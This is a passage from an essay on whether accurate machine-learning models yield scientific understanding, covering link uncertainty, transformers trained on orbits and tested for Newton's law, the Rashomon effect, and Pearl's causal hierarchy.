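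Some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, which is close to the strong version of the thesis. Chirimuuta finds this change in the word's meaning unsatisfactory. The example of the cells supports her view, because it raises a question that researchers want to answer and that prediction and control do not answer.

### Evidence that a model fits its target

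Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that understanding is limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the subject it is supposed to represent. She thinks critics of learned models have wrongly blamed something else.

She begins with a transparent model. To find out why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated, Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, each representing a household that is content if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, the household moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no household needs a segregated neighbourhood to be content.

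The model showed how segregation *could* arise without racist institutions, but not how it had arisen in any actual city, because nobody had evidence that the preferences it assumed were driving people's moves. Researchers began to supply limited evidence of this in the early 1990s. They could not have found it by studying the model more closely, whether they ran it with coins or on a computer.

Sullivan then compares three networks she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, using records up to 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine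 check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will fall ill. To Sullivan this suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. In that respect it is like a barometer, and she thinks it shows only how it is possible to predict disease from records.

The second network identifies skin cancer from photographs, and its makers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Here the link is strong, because doctors already have extensive evidence relating a mole's appearance to cancer. Sullivan thinks this network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for white skin, on which its makers mainly trained it.

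The third model is shown the faces of a gay person and a straight person from a dating website and identifies which is which. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Yet they noted that the model also relied on features such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Its high accuracy therefore explains very little about where sexual orientation comes from.

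These cases make a convincing argument that evidence matters, but they don't show that opacity is harmless. If three plants get the same small amount of water and different amounts of light, the differences in their growth show that light matters, but all three may still be short of water. Beisbart also repeats an objection he first made with Tim Räz, that explanatory understanding requires an account of why something *actually* happens and Sullivan's networks do not supply one. For example, Deep Patient may correctly predict a man's disease without anyone learning why he develops it.

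Sullivan compares not knowing how a network works with not knowing how a climate program calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which of several methods the computer uses. But the scientist knows what a factorial is and can check the answer on paper. Nobody can similarly describe the function that maps a person's medical records to their future illnesses.

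Sullivan accepts that people would understand very little if they knew only a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks users of networks know more than that, because they know how the training works and can make saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the result. These maps can reveal that a program for telling dogs from wolves relies on the snow behind the wolves. But each map covers a single image, so it is weak evidence of how the network works in general.

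She also considers an objection to her own view, that once researchers have gathered enough evidence for the link, their understanding might come entirely from the evidence and not from the model. She answers that Schelling's model still explains why a population with those preferences tends to become segregated. This is persuasive for Schelling's model, whose mechanism anyone can follow, but less so for the skin-cancer network, since the doctors' understanding of moles came first.

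### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart asks what it would take to understand why an event happens by using a network that predicts it. He considers a scientist who knows how to train the network and read its output, but not what it does with the data in between. He collects conditions that most theories of understanding share, rather than defending one theory, and the town's official meets them poorly.

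| Condition | The official with the rent program |
|---|---|
| There is an explanation, which contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and nothing irrelevant. | Nobody knows whether the program contains one. |
| The explanation is true, or at least fits the main facts. | Good forecasts count in its favour, if it exists. |
| The person accepts it. | The official can accept only that there is some explanation in there. |
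| The person can draw conclusions from it. | The official can draw conclusions only from the program's answers. |
| The person has good reason to accept it. | The official has good reason to trust the forecasts. |

Most of the difficulty is in the first row. Beisbart rewrites a network's prediction as an argument. In the official's case, the first premise would be that wages, permits and the tax rate have certain values today. The second would be that the town behaves in such a way that the program correctly turns these values into later rents. The conclusion would be that rents will reach a certain level. The second premise is only a claim that the program is right. It may be possible to break it down into statements about landlords and tenants, but nobody has done so.

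A conventional weather simulation contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe fluids in very different settings. Researchers have trained networks that forecast almost as well, and some that forecast better, with hardly any knowledge of weather built into them. A scientist can point to the explanation in the simulation, but not in the network. Researchers did find Newton's law of gravitation inside a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had already built other parts of Newton's mechanics into it, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

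He compares accepting that a network contains an explanation to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know where it is. The councillor with the well-informed friend is in an uncomfortably similar position.

Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring from a network's success that it contains an explanation. He admits that if one network predicted an extremely broad range of things, it would be hard to see how it could do so without tracking laws or causes. But he thinks that the networks of 2025 typically had too narrow a range to support this inference, and that they might have succeeded by picking up correlations.

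Beisbart is more generous about what people can gain by using a network skilfully. A scientist who has run it many times may be able to anticipate its answers, as Lenhard said of simulations. Beisbart counts this as some degree of *objectual* understanding, but not as explanatory understanding, because the scientist's expectations don't rest on an explanation. If the scientist has to run the network for every answer, he thinks that only the scientist and the network together have the ability.

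Comparing several runs can also reveal a cause. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a learned model of the Earth's surface temperature with and without the influence of human activity. Only the run with human influence reproduced the observed warming, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. This works only if the model tracks the real connections and the changed input doesn't stand in for a cause that the model leaves out. The council's building permits would fail the second requirement. Researchers usually need to know a good deal about the explanation already before they can rule out an omitted cause of this kind.

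### The feeling of understanding

An official may feel strongly that they understand the market without having an explanation of it. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that people often confuse this feeling with understanding when they judge what simulations offer. He wants people to use explicit criteria for what is relevant to an explanation instead of appealing to the feeling.

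The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how unreliable the feeling of understanding can be. Ylikoski (2009) describes their method in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale to rate their understanding of many devices and systems, then tried to explain in detail how some of them worked. After each explanation, they rated again how much they had known at the start. They repeated this rating after answering a question that experts consider central to the system, and again after reading an expert's explanation.

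Across several studies the ratings fell sharply from one round to the next, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly accurately and went wrong mainly about explanations, so general overconfidence does not fully account for the result.

Keil suggested several causes. One is that people mistake what they can see in an object for knowledge they remember. A cyclist looking at a bicycle can see how the chain meets the wheel, and may not notice that they couldn't draw it from memory. An official with a program that answers in a second could similarly mistake its answers for their own understanding of rents. Another cause is that people seldom have to give explanations, so they rarely find out that they can't.

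Ylikoski suspects that scientists are prone to the illusion too. They have the same cognitive abilities as everybody else, and their journals have detailed rules for presenting data but none for presenting explanations. They also have no expert's answer to compare with their own, and they depend on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they cannot test. He offers these as hypotheses about scientists, since Rozenblit and Keil studied ordinary people.

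The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied the idea to AI in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may come to believe they understand more than they do, overlook questions the tools can't address, and wrongly assume that the tools are neutral. Like Ylikoski, they argued that such mistakes are likely but didn't measure how often they occur.

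Incomplete understanding is an illusion only if people think it is complete, so critics can take talk of illusion too far. Kepler knew that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and his discovery gave Newton something to explain. Similarly, an official who says "the tax will probably lower rents, and I don't know why" is not mistaken about what they know. If an official claims to understand more than that, the remedy is to switch off the program and ask them for an explanation.

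### What is left of the thesis

The strong version, that the official understands the market as fully as anyone could, is wrong because nobody can say what explanation, if any, a learned model contains. The dominoes, the motor cortex and Deep Patient each leave people with a "why" question that correct answers do not settle. Opacity in Humphreys's sense adds little to the case against the strong version, because it affects simulations that scientists know to contain explanations.

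None of that refutes the weak version, which is consistent with the official possibly lacking explanatory understanding. Beisbart gives it some support when he accepts that a person who has learned to anticipate what a network will do has objectual understanding.

The barometer example does count against the weak version, because an official whose program can't distinguish signs from causes can't plan interventions at all. Link uncertainty also counts against it, because without evidence that the program fits this town, and not only the records that the supplier used, the official has no good reason to think that their skill applies to the real market. Beisbart's point about the pair is harder to rebut, since an official who must run the program for every answer hasn't shown that they understand anything on their own. The illusion of depth makes these problems worse, because such an official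 may be the last to notice them.

A defender of the weak version can argue that the official would differ from the councillor with the telephone only if the official had evidence that the program is right about interventions in this town, could predict many of its answers, and knew the limits of that ability.

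## Does accurate prediction show that a model has captured the underlying law?

Beisbart accepted that a network's success could in principle show that it contains an explanation. Nobody can check that inference on the town's rents, because nobody knows the true law of rents. It is easier to check on planets, because the law behind their orbits is known. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict orbits very accurately, but Newton derived them from a law of gravitation that also covers cannonballs and tides. Researchers can therefore train a network on orbits alone and test whether it learns Newton's law.

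### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets around one star. They recorded each body's position every week in half of the records and every six months in the rest. They trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The records contained only positions, not masses, speeds or forces.

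The transformer's forecasts for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999 out of a possible 1. R² is the share of the variation in the true positions that the forecasts account for. Planets don't move far in a week, so assuming that they stay put gives fairly good forecasts one step ahead. The transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's at one step and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps. By Friedman's standard, under which only predictions count, this is a very good model of planetary motion.

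### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that a network could not pass by forecasting alone, so they examined what it does with a small amount of new information. A few examples are always consistent with many rules, so anything that learns from examples must favour some rules over others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. A physicist learning a new fact about orbits from a few examples would expect it to depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. In Newton's mechanics, those quantities make up the *state* of the system, and together they determine what happens next.

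The probe has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, here Newton's, which settles what counts as the state.
2. They make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For the orbits they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and in each one the answer was a different weighted sum of the parts of the state.
3. They take a fresh copy of the trained network for each dataset and train it a little further on that dataset, which is called fine-tuning.
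4. They give every copy the same new inputs and record how similar its answers are for each pair of inputs.
5. They repeat the exercise with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly, and compare the two.

A hundred examples may not settle what the right answer to a new input is, so the researchers don't mark the answers in step 4 as right or wrong. They look at which inputs the network treats alike. For the orbits, their measure for two inputs *x* and *x*′ was

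*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)]²

where *m* is the fine-tuned copy and the average runs over all the datasets. The nearer this is to zero, the more alike the answers. A network that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would match the oracle on every pair. The transformer came nowhere near this. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in almost the same state.

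### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested for the law directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points. They had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which meant that the network didn't need to know any masses. Its predictions were still poor.

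Next the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five left out distance. The researchers also ran the search on predictions from the oracle, a very simple learner that looked up the two known cases with the most similar states. It found Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the search itself was not the problem.

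Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, which may be too strong. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression always returns some formula. If no short formula fits the network's predictions, the search can easily return a different formula for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network follows no simple law, but weaker evidence that it follows a different law for each sample.

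The test may also have been unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Nobody could work out the mass, or the force, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two true force values from every test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do carry information about the masses and the force. This transformer yielded the formula *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is also wrong.

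They also tested three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test was small and the models have since been replaced by their makers, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

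### Frogs and Othello boards

Gravity might be an unusually hard case, so Vafa and colleagues repeated the probe on two simpler worlds. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes the first as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. A listener who hears only the calls has to work out which pad the frog is on. If the frog starts on pad 1, it ends on pad 3 after either "right, right" or "right, stay, right".

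In a world like this, with a limited number of states, the researchers can give each state a random answer of 0 or 1 and summarise the probe in two measures:

- *Respecting state* is the probability that the network gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, such as the two series of calls above.
- *Distinguishing state* is 1 minus the probability that it gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to different states.

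A network needs to do well on both, because one that output 1 for every input would respect state perfectly but wouldn't distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

With five pads, every trained network always predicted a legal call. But on the probe, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did well with two or three pads and worse as the row got longer.

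The second world was the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. After the transformer had trained on 20 million games, its top predicted move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not improved either score. Training on games did help on other tasks. When the researchers trained both transformers to identify which colour had more tiles on the board, the one already trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

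A network fine-tuned to draw the whole board often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks tend to lump together boards that allow the same next moves, because predicting the next move doesn't require telling them apart. The probe supports this. The transformer was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than those with different legal moves (0.63), and the other four types of network showed the same gap.

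The networks may still have kept track of the board. The frog can make the same calls from pads 2, 3 and 4, but a network that never predicts an illegal call must somehow track the frog's position, because the legal calls change at the last pad. Researchers who look inside Othello networks have recovered much of the board. The probe is a more demanding test of whether the network relies on that information when it has to learn something new.

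### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues did not establish why their transformer failed to learn Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason and made three changes to the set-up.

The first change was to the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from examples which positions are near each other. Liu and colleagues examined the published transformer and found that it had learned this only roughly. They could recover each bin's position from the network's internal representation with an R² of only 0.86, and points that lay on a circle in space appeared inside the network as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this imprecisely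 can't measure distances well, and it needs distances to compute a force.

In smaller experiments on a simple wave, they found that the error in the map was approximately

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the bins and giving the network ordinary numbers.

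Vafa and colleagues had tried that too, and found that it worked less well. A model that predicts many steps ahead feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors grow. In Liu and colleagues' first attempts, the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training while still training the network to predict the true next position. The network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it beat the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

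These two changes improved the network's forecasts, but it still did not learn Newton's law. The third change was to the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities that could be recovered from a weighted sum of internal activity in networks with different contexts. The table gives the approximate R² for each.

| Context | Size and orientation of the ellipse | Force |
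|---|---|---|
| 100 past positions | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 past positions | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The reason for the difference lies in the mathematics of Newton's law. For short time steps Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − Δ*t*² *GM* **r**(now)/*r*³

where *M* is the star's mass and **r** the planet's position measured from the star. The first two terms on the right carry the planet straight on at its present speed. The last is the effect of the star's pull. A network that has only two positions can easily work out the straight line, but to predict well it must also supply the last term, which amounts to computing the force. A network with a hundred positions has another option. It can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done, without using forces at all.

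The network that fitted ellipses also made the better long-range forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the most accurate model can therefore fail to find the law. In this case, it would have meant rejecting the network that computed forces.

Liu and colleagues' study has two limits. First, it gave every star the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass from half to five times the sun's. Two positions are enough to predict the next only if the mass is already known, so a network that sees only two positions could not have done Vafa and colleagues' task. Second, finding the force inside a network shows that the information is there, but not whether the network would use it to solve new problems. The inductive bias probe tests this by retraining the network on new problems.

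### Newton's law from real orbits

Three years before the probe, another group had extracted Newton's law from a network. Beisbart had this work in mind when he wrote of "explanation in, explanation out". In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 real bodies, comprising the sun, planets and larger moons. They designed a network for the task rather than using a general-purpose transformer. One part of the network computes an interaction between each pair of bodies, and the interaction on one body is equal and opposite to that on the other. The acceleration of each body is the total interaction on it divided by an adjustable number.

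Those are Newton's second and third laws, and the adjustable number serves as mass. The researchers left the masses, and how the interaction depends on distance, to be learned in training. They then ran a symbolic regression on the part that computes the interaction. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

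Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's own calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose forecasts began to drift after several months. Chirimuuta's brain models became harder to understand as they became more accurate, but here a short formula was both more accurate and easier to understand than the network. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should work at any scale, even for galaxies, while the network is reliable only for inputs like those in its training.

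The network started with the assumptions that bodies exert forces on one another and that forces produce accelerations, which were themselves major discoveries by Newton. It added the inverse-square law and the masses, which are not trivial. An economist who wanted to repeat the exercise on the town would first need to know the equivalent of Newton's second and third laws for landlords and tenants.

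### Equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gives three such formulas as an example, and the first two share no variables.

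Neural networks show the same effect. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only its random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data, and each gave a different picture of how the inputs mattered.

If 32 models predict equally well but describe the underlying process differently, their accuracy can't show that any particular one is right. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, applies this point to statisticians who try to work out which model generated their data. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. Rudin thinks researchers can pursue accuracy, simplicity and causality together.

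Two suppliers could therefore sell the council equally accurate programs that give different predictions about the tax. One program might rely mainly on wages and the other on building permits. Their rent predictions will match as long as wages and permits rise and fall together, as they did in the town's records, but may differ once the council does something that changes only one of them.

### Is the ellipse a correct model too?

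In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the 2026 study, Liu objects to treating Newton's law as the only right answer. People can predict where a thrown ball will land by extending its curve, without calculating any forces. Newtonian physics is itself inaccurate near the speed of light but still useful at lower speeds. Liu argues that if a network has only one task, many world models may perform it equally well, and one that fits ellipses is as valid as one that computes forces.

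The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so their orbits around the star are ellipses. Kepler's laws are true of these orbits, and it would be odd to say that Kepler knew nothing about how planets move.

But the defence applies better to Liu and colleagues' network than to the original transformer it is meant to defend. That transformer had a poor map of space and probably lacked Kepler's geometry too. The force on a planet points at its star, so anyone who knows where the two bodies are can give the force's direction without knowing Newton's law. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a similar transformer with 7,000 bins per axis and fine-tuned it to predict forces from 25 examples per orbit. Its predicted directions scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that every direction is right and 0 means that they are no better than chance.

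A true Keplerian model also applies to fewer situations than Newton's law does. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, a network that fits ellipses to past positions would still predict the Earth's old path, with a year of 365 days. By Newton's law, the Earth's present speed would be too low to hold it in that orbit. The Earth would swing in to a third of its present distance from the sun and back out again in about 140 days. The network could fit the new ellipse only after it was given enough positions from the new orbit, so it could not predict the change.

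Doubling the sun's mass is an intervention, so the questions that the Keplerian model can't answer include the ones the official needs to answer in order to plan. Liu accepts part of this, noting that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion and that training on more varied tasks might push a network towards Newton's physics. The Keplerian model is still enough for somebody who only wants to know where Mars will be next year.

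### Later models

Work from 2026 suggests that better design can bring networks closer to the laws, but that accurate forecasts remain an unreliable sign that a network has learned them. Christou and colleagues raised the score for force direction from 0.34 to 0.54 by giving the network positions relative to the star and training it to predict how its own representation of a planet would change. The improvement, which rests on a single training run, persisted when they doubled the star's mass without retraining. One of their additions cut the average squared error in position by about two thirds, but it made the forecast orbits worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit.

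*LaWM* (2026), which builds a principle from mechanics into a model that learns from video, reports a similar problem with ordinary tests. Most of the methods it compares had nearly the same error under standard conditions. Methods with physics built in did better when training data was scarce or when the test went beyond the range of that data.

The most encouraging results for learned models come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They took six video generators and trained them further on videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. Nothing in the training rewarded a generator for obeying a law. The researchers then tested three features of a real pendulum: that it resonates when the ceiling shakes at its natural frequency, that it moves along an arc, and that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. The last effect is small. For a swing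 that reaches an angle *θ* (in radians), the time per swing is

*T* ≈ *T*₀(1 + *θ*²/16)

where *T*₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees, and the effect accounted for less than 1 per cent of the motion in the training videos. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six generators reproduced all three features. The best of them also responded correctly in 60 of 63 trials in which the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through.

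A network that nobody taught any physics can come to obey a law, at least in its behaviour, but its accuracy didn't show whether it had. Li and colleagues call accuracy and a law "separate targets". They trained two further networks on the same videos, without the generators' earlier training on other video. On familiar scenes, these made about half the error of the best generator. But neither could keep the lamp's shape when the lamp started from a single picture at a steep angle, and both merged three lamps into one. In another test, removing a small part of a network made its error 4.5 times larger but left all three features of the pendulum intact.

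Li and colleagues could run these tests because they had the pendulum's equation. Vafa and colleagues likewise needed Newton's definition of a state, and they acknowledge that their probe works only if somebody specifies a world model to test for. Vafa told MIT he hopes that methods which succeed where the truth is known will deserve more trust where it isn't. A supplier could try this by simulating towns with known rules, training its program on their records and checking whether the program recovers the rules. Success would be some reason to trust the program on the real town, if real landlords behave enough like the simulated ones.

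## When can a model that forecasts also say what an intervention would do?

A network that fits ellipses to past orbits can forecast where the Earth will be next year, but not where it would be if somebody doubled the sun's mass. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions into three levels, with forecasts and interventions on different levels. Other researchers have since proved how much we can learn about one level from a model that answers questions at another.

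### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match Pearl's levels to the activities of seeing, doing and imagining. Each level has its own notation:

- *Seeing*: *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* among the cases where *x* happens to hold. How common are high rents in towns that tax empty flats?
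- *Doing*: *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* when someone sets *X* to *x* from outside. How likely are high rents if this council imposes the tax?
- *Imagining*: *P*(*yₓ* | *x*′, *y*′) is the probability that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ happened instead. The town taxed empty flats and rents rose. Would they have risen without the tax?

Suppose a model has a rule for each variable that sets its value based on its causes. To find the effect of setting a variable *X* to the value *x*, written do(*x*), an analyst replaces the rule for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other rule alone. The usual causes of *X* then no longer influence it, so the analyst can attribute any resulting difference to *X*.

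An official may ask the rent program what would happen if a town were made to adopt a certain tax, and get a figure that only describes what to expect in a town that chose that tax, because the towns in the program's records chose their own taxes. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) makes the same point about world models for robots. These models usually estimate the next state from recorded actions, and whatever caused a recorded action may also have affected what came next.

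### Two shops with identical records

Suppose a shop has recorded for many years which weeks it ran a promotion and whether sales were high. At least two explanations would fit these records.

In world A, promotions cause sales. The manager tosses a coin each week and runs a promotion if it lands heads. Sales are high in 80 per cent of weeks with a promotion and 20 per cent of weeks without one.

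In world B, promotions have no effect on sales. Half of all weeks fall in a busy season, when sales are high 80 per cent of the time, and half in a quiet season, when they are high 20 per cent of the time. The manager runs a promotion in every busy week and never in a quiet one, and the records don't show which season a week was in.

The shares of all weeks come out the same in both worlds:

| | High sales | Low sales |
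|---|---|---|
| **Promotion** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| **No promotion** | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

A model fitted to these records would forecast an 80 per cent probability of high sales in a promoted week. That forecast is correct in both worlds as long as the manager keeps the same habits.

Now the owner orders a promotion every week, whatever the season. In world A,

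*P*(high | do(promotion)) = 0.8

In world B the order doesn't change the seasons, so

*P*(high | do(promotion)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If the owner bans promotions instead, sales are high 20 per cent of the time in world A and still 50 per cent in world B. A promotion therefore raises the chance of high sales by 60 percentage points in world A and doesn't change it in world B, but no analyst could tell from the records alone which world the shop is in.

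Taking a drug can even predict survival when the drug itself makes survival less likely. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug whose takers survive 74 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of other patients. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if every patient had to take it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, so most of the takers would have lived anyway. If a hospital relied on the correct forecast and treated everyone, 15 more patients in every hundred would die than if it withdrew the drug.

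### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the shop is the normal case. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. "Almost never" here means that if someone picked a system's causal rules at random from all the possibilities, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. They connect the result with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar result with a different mathematical definition of a negligible set.

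A longer record or a bigger computer doesn't help. A million years of weekly sales would only confirm the four percentages in the table.

The theorem also distinguishes predicting what an intervention would do from working out what would have happened without it. Suppose the shop is in world A and an experiment has confirmed the figures of 80 and 20 per cent. Of the promoted weeks with high sales, how many would have had high sales anyway? If a fifth of all weeks have high sales whatever the shop does, the answer is 20 out of every 80, or a quarter. But if promotions put customers off in a fifth of weeks, so that sales are high only without one, and in all other weeks sales are high only with one, the answer is none. Both possibilities give the same experimental results, because the shop can't observe the same week both with and without a promotion.

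Despite the theorem, a forecaster's answer about an intervention can be right. In world A the model's 80 per cent is right, although its user has no grounds for believing so. The records also limit what the answer can be. An order to promote every week would not change the weeks that were already promoted, and those with high sales make up 40 per cent of all weeks. The unpromoted half could then have low sales in every week or high sales in every week, so the answer must lie between 40 and 90 per cent.

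The theorem is about what the data contain, so it applies to people as well as to learned models. An economist with the same records and no further assumptions couldn't determine what an intervention would do either. But people who already know the causal rules don't need to infer them. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows Newton's laws can calculate the effect of an intervention.

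*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews research on large networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In one analysis, the networks' internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which. In another, such networks did not yet beat simpler methods at predicting how cells respond to a perturbation. Both results are what we would expect if the networks had learned mostly from observing cells rather than perturbing them, though they don't show that the problem is permanent.

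### What breaks the tie

The simplest remedy is an experiment. If the owner tosses a coin each week to decide whether to run a promotion, the season can no longer influence the choice. After 100 weeks, about 50 will have had a promotion. Of those, about 40 will have high sales in world A and about 25 in world B.

Assumptions about structure can replace an experiment. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that doctors' choices are related to patients' chances only through blood pressure. The analyst can then compare patients who have the same blood pressure. Among the 24 per cent with high blood pressure, all of those on the drug survive, and 70 per cent of those not on it. Among the other 76 per cent, the figures are 1.6 and 31 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

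*P*(survive | do(drug)) ≈ 0.24 × 1.00 + 0.76 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

*P*(survive | do(no drug)) ≈ 0.24 × 0.70 + 0.76 × 0.31 ≈ 0.40

These are the true effects, and the analyst found them without treating anybody. But the analyst can't confirm the assumption about blood pressure from the records. If doctors also looked at how ill each patient seemed, the same calculation would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

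Analysts usually draw such assumptions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods for working out which questions at each level can be answered from a given diagram and data. Questions at the imagining level usually also require the equations behind the arrows, or at least some knowledge about those equations, as Pearl explains in his note *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

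Even the right diagram may not be enough to predict what an intervention would do. In world B, the manager never ran a promotion in the quiet season, so an analyst who had a record of the seasons still could not compare promoted and unpromoted weeks within that season. If the manager had sometimes run a promotion in the quiet season by mistake, the records would have allowed that comparison.

The tie also breaks if somebody has already intervened. If head office once imposed promotions on its shops in alphabetical order, a model fitted to those weeks could learn the true effect of a promotion without any theory of customers, because alphabetical order has nothing to do with demand. For the rent program, the corresponding data would come from towns where a court or a lottery decided on the tax. How the towns in the supplier's records came to have their taxes therefore matters more to the council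 than how many towns there are.

### Causal models from agents that adapt

The argument so far has gone from data to models, but other results concern what an agent must have learned if it keeps choosing well when circumstances change. A theorem that the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 is much weaker than the version people often quote, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy what they proved.

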